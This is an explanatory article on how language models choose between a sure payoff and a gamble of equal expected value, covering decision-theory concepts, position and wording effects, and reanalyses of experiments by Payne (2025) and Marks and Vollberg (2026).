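# How language models choose between a sure payoff and a gamble of equal expected value

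## What a choice between equal expected values can show

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They continue whatever text they receive, and when the text is a question the continuation is usually an answer. Researchers who want to know how such systems handle risk have borrowed a question from economics and psychology: they offer a certain amount, say 10 dollars, against a gamble with the same average payoff, say a 50% chance of 20 dollars and otherwise nothing. Then they count how often the model takes the certain amount. That count, as a percentage of valid answers, is the sure share. (Refusals drop out of it, so 72 sure choices, 18 gambles and 10 refusals make a sure share of 80%.)

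A model may choose the sure payoff most of the time because it dislikes risk, because of how it breaks ties, or because of how the prompt is written. If it compares only expected values, it has no reason to prefer either option but must still choose one. Its answers may also depend on which option comes first or on a word such as "guaranteed". Each of these causes can produce the same percentage of sure choices, so separating them takes a little theory and some arithmetic.

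### Lotteries, averages and spread

Decision theorists use "lottery", rather than the everyday word "gamble", for any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. The coin flip above is {$20, 0.5; $0, 0.5} in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The certain $10 is also a lottery, a trivial one that pays $10 with probability 1.

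The expected value (EV) of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the coin flip, that is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, the same as the sure amount. The two options differ only in how far their outcomes lie from the EV. Variance, the usual measure of this spread, is the average squared distance from the EV. It is 0 for the sure amount and 100 for the coin flip, which always pays 10 more or 10 less than its EV. A gamble whose EV equals the sure amount is called a mean-preserving gamble.

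Variance is a slightly unreliable measure of risk, though. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, gave the definition that economists now use. A distribution becomes riskier when some probability moves from the middle to both tails and the mean stays the same, a change called a mean-preserving spread. They proved that this is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero, and to making the distribution worse for every risk-averse chooser. A lottery can have a larger variance than another without being riskier by this definition. For example, a lottery that pays 6 with probability 90% and 46 with probability 10% has the same EV as the coin flip, 10, and a larger variance (144 against 100). Plenty of cautious people would still choose it over the coin flip because it never pays less than 6. Other cautious people would not, and neither lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the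 other.

This difficulty doesn't arise when one of the options is certain. Every gamble with a mean of 10 is a mean-preserving spread of a certain 10, so every risk-averse chooser prefers the certain 10.

### Why a risk-averse chooser takes the sure amount

The standard account of risk aversion uses utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. In expected utility theory, a rational chooser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities, which may not be the one with the highest probability-weighted sum of dollars. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility function is concave (its graph bends downwards), and the chooser is risk-averse.

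A chooser with the utility function u(x) = √x prefers a sure $10 to a coin flip between $20 and nothing. The sure $10 has a utility of about 3.16, while the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 + 0.5 × √0, or about 2.24. The first $10 adds 3.16 to utility and the next $10 adds only 1.31, so an even chance of gaining the second $10 doesn't make up for an even chance of losing the first. A chooser with a convex utility function, such as u(x) = x², is risk-seeking and takes the gamble.

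A concave utility function may not be the right explanation for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. One gets no value from a second cup because she cannot tolerate it. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Their choices are the same, so the reason cannot be inferred from them. The economist Matthew Rabin also showed in 2000 that an expected utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so caution over small sums probably does not come from the declining value of extra wealth. Below, "risk-averse" means preferring the sure amount to a gamble of equal EV, whatever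 the reason.

### Why a risk-neutral chooser may take it too

If utility is linear, so that 20 dollars are worth exactly twice as much as 10, both options have the same expected utility. The chooser is then indifferent, and expected utility theory gives no reason to take one over the other.

Experiments usually require one option and do not accept "either is fine", so an indifferent chooser has to break the tie somehow. Any way of doing so is consistent with risk neutrality. The chooser might pick at random and take the sure option half the time. It might also follow a fixed rule, as many short computer programs do when they compare two expected values and return the first option in the list if the values are equal. Another program might break ties by returning the option with the smaller variance. That program would take the sure 10 in every trial, but would switch to the gamble if its expected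 value rose to 10.01.

Similarly, a model that never chooses the sure payoff does not necessarily have a taste for risk. A choice between options of exactly equal expected value rules out little more than a clear preference for the option not taken.

### Sweetening one side

Sweetening, which means raising the value of one option slightly and checking whether the choice reverses, can help show whether a chooser was only breaking a tie. Suppose a chooser takes the sure 10 over a 50% chance of 20. If the prize rises to 22, the gamble's EV becomes 11, and a risk-neutral chooser now takes it every time. The square-root chooser still takes the sure 10, because its expected utility is 3.16 and the improved gamble's is about 2.35. That chooser switches to the gamble only when the prize passes 40, twice its original size.

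Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes the same contrast using a bet with an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the bet. A risk-averse person rejects it, and would still reject it if the possible gain were slightly larger.

A smaller sweetener can rule out a weaker aversion to risk. A reversal at 22 shows that any aversion is worth less than 1 dollar of EV in this choice, but the aversion could still be worth 10 cents. A chooser who ranks options by EV first and safety second would switch to the gamble for any sweetener, however small. One could call that a very weak preference for safety or a very consistent way of breaking ties. Choice data cannot separate the two descriptions, and for most purposes the difference does not matter.

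A choice that does not reverse needs more careful interpretation. One possibility is that the model cannot compare the options, which is what philosophers mainly use sweetening to study. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who cannot rank a military career against the priesthood still cannot rank them after the military salary goes up a little. This explanation is unlikely for two sums in the same currency, but more plausible when a prompt sets lives against money. Another possibility is that the answer does not depend on the numbers. A model that always picks the option containing the word "certain" would look risk-averse at a prize of 22, but it would also pick the certain 10 over an even chance of a million. A sweetening test is therefore most informative when the experimenter keeps raising the prize until the choice flips, because a preference based on the amounts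 will change at some prize, while a response to the wording may never change.

### The certainty equivalent

The strength of a chooser's risk aversion can be measured by the gamble's certainty equivalent (CE), the sure amount at which the chooser is indifferent between taking it and taking the gamble. For the square-root chooser the CE is 5, because √5 (about 2.24) equals the expected utility of the coin flip. This chooser would accept a sure 5 in place of a gamble that pays 10 on average, giving up 5 in expected payoff to avoid the risk. Machina (2008) notes in *Expected Utility Hypothesis* that a risk-averse chooser's CE is always below the gamble's mean and a risk-lover's is always above it. For a risk-neutral chooser the two are equal.

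To find a CE, an experimenter holds the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount from 5 to 15 in steps of 1. The square-root chooser takes the sure option at every amount above 5. A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble up to 9 and the sure option from 11. At 10 the options tie, and the way the chooser breaks the tie slightly shifts the estimate. A risk-neutral chooser who breaks ties towards certainty switches between 9 and 10, so a midpoint estimate gives a CE of 9.5. One who breaks them towards the gamble gets an estimate of 10.5. An estimate of 9.5 on this grid is therefore consistent with perfect risk neutrality and a harmless tie-breaking habit, but the same chooser would take the sure option 100% of the time in an experiment run only at the tie.

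### Position and labels

A model's choice may depend partly on the order in which the options are listed, and all of the above assumes that it doesn't. Suppose a researcher asks a model the coin-flip question 200 times and counterbalances the order, listing the sure option first in half the trials and second in the other half. The model takes the sure option in 90 of the 100 trials where it comes first and in 70 of the 100 where it comes second. The sure share is the average of the two rates, 80%.

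The same 200 answers also give the first-listed share. The model chose the first option in 90 of the 100 trials with the sure option first and in 30 of the 100 with the gamble first. This share is therefore 60%, whereas a model with no position effect would score 50%. The model leaned strongly towards the sure option and more weakly towards whichever option came first. It chose the sure option 90% of the time when that option came first and 70% when it came second. This 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is not a likely explanation. A researcher who had used only one order would have reported 90% or 70% and could not have detected the position effect.

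Here is how that model compares with some simpler ones (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Takes sure when it is first | Takes sure when it is second | Sure share | First-listed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Always picks the sure option | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Always picks the first option | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Picks at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

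After counterbalancing, a model that always picks the first option chooses the sure option 50% of the time, so on that number alone it looks indifferent, just like a model that picks at random. Counterbalancing keeps the position effect from inflating the average but doesn't remove it, and the effect is visible only when the results are split by order. If the orders are uneven, the average is wrong too. For example, if the sure option comes first in 80 out of 100 trials, the same model chooses it 80% of the time.

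Many prompts label the options A and B, and a model may also favour one letter. If A always stands first, a preference for A and a preference for the first position produce identical data. To separate them, the researcher needs all four combinations, with the sure option first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B. Across these combinations, a model that always answers "A" picks the sure option 50% of the time and the first-listed option 50% of the time, so its bias shows up only in the count of letters.

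A position effect at a tie is not necessarily a defect, because "take the first" is as sensible a rule as any when two options are equally good. Sweetening the gamble by raising its prize to 22 helps here too. If the model then takes the gamble in both orders, position was only breaking the tie. If it still takes whichever option comes first, position is overriding value, and the answers are poor evidence about risk at any setting.

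### What two hundred identical answers establish

Language models usually produce text by sampling: at each step the program draws the next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Repeating the prompt estimates how often each answer comes up. If 200 independent runs give 200 sure choices, the prompt's true rate is very probably above 98.5%, because a prompt with a rate of exactly 98.5% would produce an unbroken run of 200 only about one time in twenty. (Independence matters. Experimenters can turn the randomness of the sampling down to zero, and then 200 runs are close to being 200 copies of one answer.)

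Two hundred unanimous runs of one prompt tightly bound how often the model chooses the sure option on that prompt, but they give no information about other wordings. Suppose that five of ten wordings of the coin-flip question always produce the sure option and the other five always produce the gamble. The sure share across all ten is 50%, but an experimenter who tested only one wording would report either 100% or 0%, with great apparent precision. It is often better to spread the 200 runs over 20 wordings, with ten runs each. Ten sure choices out of ten put the lower bound on a single wording's rate at only about 74%, but the experimenter can see whether the wordings agree.

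*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies two kinds of reliability from psychology to language models. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same question. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of a question meant to measure the same thing. A stable attitude to risk requires both, but repeating one prompt can only provide evidence of test-retest reliability.

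### People at the same kind of tie

In the best-known human study of choices with equal expected value, the wording changed which option most people chose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia a story about a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved is 200 either way, and 72% took the sure option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the sure option.

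The share of people who chose the sure option moved by 50 points, even though the outcomes and probabilities stayed the same. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In their account, the value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, which makes people cautious when outcomes are described as lives saved and willing to gamble when they are described as lives lost.

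The disease problem cannot rule out that the students were indifferent and the wording tipped them one way or the other, because the options in both versions have exactly equal EV. Other questions in the same article come close to a sweetening test, and they count against indifference because most respondents preferred the option with the worse EV. Offered a sure $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, which has an EV of $250, 84% of respondents took the $240. In a question where one participant in ten actually played for money, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, giving up $6 of EV. With losses, most respondents favored the gamble instead, judging a certain loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble loses 80 lives on average. The wording may still decide which preference people show.

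However, the sure share measures different things in humans and in models. The 72% is the share of people who chose the sure option, each answering once. For a language model, 72% might mean that it chooses the sure option on 72% of runs of a single prompt, or that it always chooses it on 72 out of 100 prompts and never on the other 28.

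## Three equal options in symbols and in stories: Payne's 2025 experiments

In August 2025 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published experiments in which language models chose between three options of equal expected value. He wanted to know whether their choices follow prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman used to explain answers to the disease problem through reference points and curved value functions. Every problem offered 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, with nothing for a failed gamble. Payne presented some problems as bare mathematics and others as stories, such as a merger or a border dispute. When the mathematical version required a choice, every valid answer named the certain option. In the stories, the certain option's share of answers ranged from 8% to 89%.

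All three options have an expected value of 0.5 (1 × 0.5, 0.5 × 1 and 0.25 × 2). If an option pays v with probability p and otherwise nothing, its variance is v² × p × (1 − p). This gives 0 for the certain option, 0.25 for the gamble with a 0.5 chance of winning, and 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 for the gamble with a 0.25 chance. Payne's appendix prints 0.375 for the last, which is the result of multiplying by the prize of 2 instead of its square. The error affects no result, because the prompts did not include the variances and the ranking stays the same. But it makes the two gambles look more alike than they are, since the riskier one has three times the variance of the other.

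The ranking also holds under Rothschild and Stiglitz's stricter definition of risk. Replacing the 1 point in the 50% gamble with a coin flip between 0 and 2 gives a 25% chance of 2 points, which has the same mean and more spread. A chooser with a concave utility function therefore ranks the certain option first and the 25% gamble last, and a chooser with a convex one does the reverse, so neither puts the 50% gamble first. A chooser who is indifferent among the three options and picks at random takes the certain one 33% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two options.

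### The problem as bare mathematics

Payne gave the mathematical version to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. (o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.) The prompt resembles an exam question. It gives a current state s₀, a reference point of 0 and three actions, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of which A₁ is the certain option. An action that leads to state ω brings a change Δ = ω − s₀, and the value of that change is V(Δ) = Δ. The model has to find the action with the highest expected V. The current state is below the reference point in the loss version and equal to it in the gain version. Both versions offer the same changes.

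One set of prompts ended by allowing the model to declare indifference if several actions were optimal. Payne used two variants of the problem, each in a loss and a gain version, and ran each of these four prompts 50 times per model. o3 declared indifference in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196, with all four exceptions in the gain version. In the other set, the model had to choose one action even if several were optimal. o3 gave 199 valid answers and GPT-4o gave 200, and all 399 named the certain option.

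Payne prints one of o3's answers in full. In it, o3 calculates the three expected values, finds them equal, and then addresses the requirement to pick one: "A natural tie-breaker is to select the risk-free option." Payne interprets this as "an aversion to variance" that comes from the models themselves, since the prompt doesn't hint that a risk-free option is desirable. He adds that this aversion seems inherent in their most rational mode of reasoning.

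### Aversion to variance or a way of breaking ties

The formula V(Δ) = Δ is a linear value function, so the decision maker in the problem is risk-neutral by definition, as o3 noted in one of its free-choice answers. This makes it hard to infer the models' own attitudes to risk from these answers. The nearly 400 declarations of indifference show mainly that the models could solve the problem, not whether either would be indifferent when asked for its own preference. The forced choices have the same limitation, because all three actions are correct answers.

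No option in Payne's problem has a higher expected value than the certain one, so a model gives up no expected value by choosing it. The answers therefore suggest at most that models rank options by expected value first and variance second, and o3's own term, "tie-breaker", describes that ranking as well as "aversion to variance" does.

Sweetening the gamble would not help much as long as the value function V stays in the prompt. If the prize in the 50% gamble rose from 1 to 1.02, its expected value would be 0.51. A₂ would then be the only correct answer, and a model that stayed with A₁ would have got the problem wrong. Measuring a real aversion would require a prompt that leaves out V and asks the model which option it would take.

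Position is another possible cause. The certain option comes first in the printed template and has the lowest number, so a model that always picks the first of several equally good actions would have given the same 399 answers. Nothing in the published prompts indicates that Payne varied the order, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the gambles first, though it would be easy to do. If the 25% gamble became A₁ and the certain option A₃, a model that breaks ties by variance would answer A₃, while one that picks the first of the tied options would answer A₁.

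o3's remark is some evidence against the position explanation, because it gives the absence of risk as the reason and doesn't mention the order. How much weight it deserves is less clear. It comes from a single answer out of 199, and the reason that a model writes down is not always what determined its choice. It is also a very conventional reason. Finance textbooks recommend the option with the lower variance when two options have the same mean, and a model that has learned from such books could repeat the recommendation without having any dislike of risk that would ever cost it something. Still, if the remark is typical, o3 was breaking the tie towards safety and would have done so in any order.

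The 399 forced choices also come from only four prompts, which differ in little more than the current state, so the result is firm for this wording but may not hold for others.

### Why the frames made no difference in symbols

The models gave the same answers to the loss and gain versions of the mathematical problem, but often gave different answers to the two versions of the stories. Payne infers that the models' biases come from the language of a problem rather than from their reasoning about risk. The value function complicates this inference too.

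In one loss version the current state was −3. Prospect theory describes a chooser who judges each outcome by its distance from a reference point, which here is 0. The certain option leads to −2.5, the middle option leads to −2 or −3 with equal probability, and the last option leads to −1 with a probability of 25% and otherwise to −3. If the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, the three options are worth about −1.581, −1.573 and −1.549, so this chooser takes the 25% gamble. In the gain version the current state was 0. If the pleasure of a gain also grows with its square root, the options are worth about 0.707, 0.5 and 0.354, so the same chooser takes the certain option.

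So the current state matters a good deal to such a chooser. It cannot matter in Payne's prompt, because the prompt counts only the change from the current state and values each point of change equally. The −3 cancels out, and a model that follows the instructions has to treat the loss and gain versions alike. The symbolic version removes the narrative and adds a linear value function, and either change could have removed the framing effect. Testing a story that states the value function, or a symbolic problem without one, would help to separate their effects.

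Even so, the contrast between the free and forced conditions shows that a model's declaration of indifference doesn't predict how it will choose when it has to. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found something similar in a different setting in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They described users who had no preference between, say, two colours. Models could report that neutrality correctly, but their choices for the user still shifted with the user's attitude to risk. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), whether a model reports a tie at all depends on the model and on the form of the question.

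### The same numbers in seven stories

Payne tested the stories on five models: GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 with and without extended thinking, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already old by then. Each model answered each version of each story 25 times, for a total of 125 answers per condition, minus a few invalid ones.

Three of the seven stories are civilian. The model plays the chief executive of a technology company considering a merger, a mid-career professional, or the head coach in a championship game. In three others, it leads "State A" in a crisis with "State B" over a group of islands, a border region or a trade route. The seventh is a French translation of the border dispute. Each option has a name and a description. In the merger story, the model can accept the current terms (0.5 points of market share for certain), make a counter-offer (a 50% chance of 1 point)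 or demand premium terms (a 25% chance of 2 points).

Here are the sure shares for six of the seven stories, pooled over the five models (all figures are percentages):

| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Career change | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Merger | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 | 25.2 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Trade route | 82.1 | 88.0 |

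Prospect theory predicts a higher sure share in the gain version. The championship game, the border dispute and the island dispute fit this prediction, and in the island dispute the models also took more risk in the loss version. The career story shows a large effect in the opposite direction, while the merger and the trade route show hardly any effect. Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts the models' choices, but that the extent depends on the context. These results support the second claim better than the first.

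Payne also scores each model individually. A score of 2 means a complete move from the certain option in the gain version to the 25% gamble in the loss version. All five models moved far in that direction in the championship game, where GPT-4o scored 1.84 and Gemini scored lowest at 1.4. In the merger, the scores were small, some positive and some negative, such as 0.08 for o3 and −0.24 for Claude 4 with extended thinking. Payne found no systematic difference between the models that reason at length and those that don't.

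The certain option comes first in every printed story, as it does in the symbolic problem, but position doesn't decide the answer here. In the loss version of the championship game, the models passed over the first option 92% of the time, mostly choosing the last instead. If they tend to take the first of several equal options, a story that gives them a reason to choose another overrides that tendency.

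Payne calls the two versions of each story frames, but they describe different situations, whereas the two versions of the disease problem differ only in wording. One version of the career story is about an industry with widespread layoffs and the other is about emerging fields with room for growth, and a sensible person might well act differently in the two.

The descriptions of the options also change less between versions than one would expect. The loss version of the career story offers a 100% chance of "preventing 0.5 points of career decline", which resembles the wording about lives saved that Tversky and Kahneman used as their gain frame. In the border dispute, the state stands to "secure" territorial control in one version and to "gain" it in the other. The loss is in the introductory paragraph, while the options offer an improvement in both versions.

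### Fifteen points behind with two minutes left

The championship game has the largest swing in the study, and its stated points also reflect what the chooser wants less well than those in any other story. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and the options are a certain lead of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of a 1-point lead and a 25% chance of a 2-point lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with the same time left. Controlling the tempo is certain to prevent the deficit from growing by 0.5 points, a balanced attack has a 50% chance of preventing 1 further point, and an all-out "blitz" has a 25% chance of preventing 2. The models chose the blitz in 85.6% of their answers to the loss version.

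A coach in a final wants to win, and the margin hardly matters. Suppose the chosen play is the last to affect the score and a coin flip settles a tie. In the tied game, the certain half-point always wins. The 50% gamble wins half the time and leaves a tie the other half, for a 75% chance of winning, and the 25% gamble gives a 62.5% chance. The options have equal expected points but very different chances of winning, so even a coach with no dislike of risk should take the certain one.

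The team is 15 points behind, so it loses whether it prevents 2 further points or half a point. Taken literally, the three options are equally worthless, and a coach can only choose between them on grounds other than the stated payoffs, such as whether an all-out offensive might start a comeback. GPT-4o argues similarly in its printed answer, where it rejects controlling the tempo as unlikely to change the outcome and chooses the blitz as the only realistic chance of affecting the score.

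This is ordinary sports strategy, and Skinner (2011) worked out the mathematics in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*. One of his examples is a basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots. Both shots average 1 point, but the variance is 1 for the two-pointer and 2 for the three-pointer. The team should shoot threes when it expects to lose and twos when it expects to win. For example, if the team is 5 points behind with two shots left and the opponent doesn't score again, two two-pointers can't win the game because they bring at most 4 points. Two three-pointers win it one time in nine, although both plans have an expected score of 2.

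For longer stretches of play Skinner treats the final margin as normally distributed, so that the chance of winning rises with

Z = (μ − μ_opp) / √(σ² + σ_opp²),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the team's score and μ_opp and σ_opp² are those of the opponent's. Z is the expected margin divided by its standard deviation. If the team expects to lose, the numerator is negative, and more variance brings Z closer to zero and improves the team's chances. If it expects to win, more variance hurts. A team that is well behind should even accept a lower average score in exchange for enough variance.

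Skinner's advice to a team in the lead involves the same trade-off as Payne's first two options, with the numbers doubled. The leading team should concede 1 point for certain rather than allow the opponent a 50% chance of 2. A coach who cares only about the probability of winning therefore avoids risk when ahead and seeks it when behind. The models' choices followed this pattern, but prospect theory predicts it too, for a different reason, and we can't tell from the championship results which reason applies. The options have equal expected value in stated points, but the chooser in the story has good reason not to value those points linearly.

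The same kind of explanation could apply to the career story, with the opposite result. For someone whose industry is laying people off, a guaranteed job in a stable field may be worth far more than a 50% chance of twice the advancement. Someone with good prospects can more safely gamble. That would account for a sure share of 87.2% in the loss version and 41.6% in the gain version, whereas prospect theory predicts a higher sure share in the gain version.

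An explanation that fits results in both directions deserves some suspicion, because one can usually find a reason afterward why points were worth more in one situation than in another. The merger fits this explanation less well. A company losing ground to its rivals might value a certain gain differently from one that is expanding, yet the share of sure choices barely changed. A fairer test would state what the points are worth, for example by paying the coach 1,000 dollars for every point on the final margin, whoever wins. If models still chose the blitz when 15 points behind, the explanation based on winning would fail.

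### Half the territory, all of it, and twice as much

The border dispute has a different problem, because its points don't all correspond to land. Negotiation secures State B's withdrawal from half of the disputed territory and counts as 0.5 points, so the whole territory should be worth 1 point. "Match", a deployment of equivalent forces, has a 50% chance of 1 point. "Escalate", an operation to secure the entire disputed region, has a 25% chance of 2 points, but the story contains no second territory to account for the second point. Escalating therefore offers a 25% chance of winning the same region that matching has a 50% chance of winning, and it brings a larger war. The stories about the islands and the trade route have the same structure, with negotiation over half of the waters or half of the routes.

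Across the three English crises, the models escalated in only 1 of more than 700 valid answers. Payne thinks this is because the language of diplomacy leads them to act like responsible statesmen. That may be part of the reason, but a model that read the story carefully and counted territory would avoid escalation even without that tendency.

In the loss version of the border dispute, the sure option received 25.2% of the answers. Escalation was so rare that nearly all of the rest went to the middle option. A chooser whose utility function over the stated points is concave throughout, or convex throughout, never ranks the middle option first. Someone who values territory and sees nothing to gain beyond 1 point could easily do so. For that person, the choice is between half of the region for certain and an even chance of all of it. These are equal in expected territory, so other considerations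 can decide between them. One of o3's printed answers in a crisis of this kind includes the objection that a settlement gives up half of the area permanently and rewards the incursion, which would invite further small seizures. In the gain version, where State A is extending its control, a settlement looks more like a success, and it received 67.5% of the answers.

### Calculating the tie and choosing anyway

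Payne had two language models read the written justifications and mark those that calculated expected values. They marked 71% to 80% of the answers to the merger and career stories, about half of those to the championship game, and only 20% to 35% of those to the crises. Payne suggests that calculation goes together with weaker framing effects, but the shares of sure choices give this little support. The career story had the most calculation and a swing of 46 points, while the trade route had the least and a swing of 6.

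o3 is the interesting exception among the models, because it calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its answers to the crises. Two of the answers that Payne prints list the same three figures of 0.5 and then reach different decisions. In one, o3 weighs the downside risk against the signal that each option sends to allies, and it matches State B's forces. In the other it notes that risk is now the decisive variable, and it negotiates. So o3 recognised the tie both times and broke it with material from the story. The symbolic problem has no such material. Once o3 had found the expected values to be equal there, little remained to distinguish the options except their variance and their order, and this may be why its forced choices were unanimous there and varied here.

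### One translation

The French version of the border dispute follows the English text closely. In the loss version, the sure share was almost the same in both languages (25.2% in English and 24.8% in French), but in the gain version it fell from 67.5% in English to 40.0% in French. Escalation was a little more common in French, at 3.3% of answers in the gain version and 6.4% in the loss version. Payne suggests that the French terms, or the French texts the models learned from, make escalation seem a more acceptable policy.

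Translating a story also rewords it, and Payne didn't test a second English wording for comparison. If two English versions could differ by 27 points, rewording alone could explain the French result. The names of the options may have affected the choices. "Match" became "égaler", which means to equal, and "escalate" became "escalader", which in everyday French means to climb over a wall or up a mountain. An experiment would need several wordings in each language to separate the effect of the language from the effect of these words.

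Another limit is that the experiments covered only five models, with 25 runs each. If one model switched from always negotiating to never negotiating, the pooled share would fall by about 20 points. The drop in the gain version is larger than that, so at least two models must have changed their answers, but possibly only two.

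## Sure shares in nine models: the equal-value trials of Marks and Vollberg

Payne's problems were all ties, so they cannot show how much expected value a model would give up for certainty. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) mixed ties with gambles of higher and lower expected value than the sure option in the same experiment. Eight of the nine models in their main comparison took the sure option on most ties. Five of those eight also took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher, roughly as expected of a model that compares expected values and chooses the sure option when they are equal.

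Marks and Vollberg mainly studied whether feelings explain models' choices, asking the models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. They adapted the choice task from *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), in which volunteers in London chose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. The volunteers, unlike the models, were paid for two randomly chosen trials.

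### The choice task

Every gamble has two equally likely outcomes, with amounts drawn from a grid of 20 values between £0.20 and £12. A gain-only trial might offer a 50% chance of winning £10 against a guaranteed £5, and a loss-only trial might offer the same choice with losses instead of wins. A mixed trial offers an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, against a guaranteed £0. The two options have equal expected value when the amounts are the same.

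The prompt includes the instruction to "select the option that you would prefer". Unlike Payne's mathematical problem, it doesn't specify how to value money, but the choice is still forced. Each run has 90 trials, 30 of each kind, and the gamble is Option A in exactly half of them. This balances letter and position, but their effects can't be separated because Option A always comes first. The word "Guaranteed" always appears with the sure option, so its effect isn't counterbalanced.

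In half of the gain-only and loss-only trials, the sure amount is within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Because all amounts come from the same coarse grid, many trials are exact ties. For most models, 572 of the 2,700 choices were ties.

### Thirty runs of one model

Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times and call each run an "LLM-participant". The run number determines which gambles appear and in what order, and these are the same for every model. In the basic version of the task, each question goes into a separate prompt, so only the run number connects the 90 answers in a run. Two runs of GPT-5.2 are therefore like two question sheets filled in by the same person. As Marks and Vollberg point out, their confidence intervals describe one model under these prompts, not a population of people or models.

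*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on units such as distinct prompts instead of the number of answers. By that standard, the sample of ties is small. A gain-only tie requires both the prize and half the prize to be on the grid, which is true of only eight prizes. Loss-only ties are possible for the same eight amounts, and there are 20 possible mixed ties. The 572 ties therefore cover at most 36 different problems (72 counting both orders), all in the same wording.

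Small differences between models may also come from differences in sampling randomness. Marks and Vollberg requested the same moderate setting for every model, but GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 run only at their higher default, and the requested setting probably had no effect on Kimi K2.5 either. More randomness tends to move a model's sure share closer to 50%.

### Ties beside better and worse gambles

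Here is how often each model gambled when the gamble had a higher, equal or lower EV than the sure option, with the sure share at equal EV in the last column (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Gambles when better | Gambles when equal | Gambles when worse | Sure share at equal EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9 | 14.0 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
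| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 27.8 | 2.6 | 72.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5 | 31.6 | 10.8 | 68.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2 | 38.1 | 8.6 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3 | 38.1 | 10.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 43.4 |

Llama 4 Maverick has the highest sure share and GPT-4o mini the lowest, and both figures would be misleading without the columns beside them.

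GPT-5.2 is a good example of tie-breaking. It took 99.2% of the better gambles, 2.6% of the worse ones and 27.8% of the equal ones, so it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value when there was one. The near-ties serve as a rough sweetening test. The square-root chooser, who would take a sure £4 over a 50% chance of £10, would turn down many of the better gambles, whereas GPT-5.2 turned down fewer than 1 in 100. It could still be slightly risk-averse, because the smallest advantage that the grid allows in a gain-only trial is 5 pence, and Marks and Vollberg don't break the results down by the size of the advantage. The pattern is even clearer for GPT-5-nano, which almost always chose the option with the higher expected value when the two differed.

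Llama 4 Maverick doesn't fit this account. It gambled on only 31.9% of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value, so tie-breaking alone cannot explain its sure share of 89.2%. A strong dislike of risk or a tendency to pick whatever comes with the word "Guaranteed" would explain this, but neither explains why the model gambled less often on equal gambles (10.8%) than on worse ones (22.8%). For any one kind of gamble, a chooser who dislikes risk should gamble least when the odds are worst. The reversal may arise because the columns contain different mixes of gain-only, loss-only and mixed trials, or the choices may be mostly noise. Marks and Vollberg lean towards noise because no formula based on the amounts of money fitted this model's choices well.

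GPT-4o mini was either fond of gambling or bad at comparing the options. It took the sure option on 43.4% of ties, which on its own is close to indifference, but it also took 53.6% of the gambles with a lower EV. Llama 3.1 70B also accepted equal and worse gambles at similar rates, but much less often (22.7% and 21.2%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the two groups. It turned down about one in six gambles with a higher EV, so at least some of its caution lowered its expected payoff.

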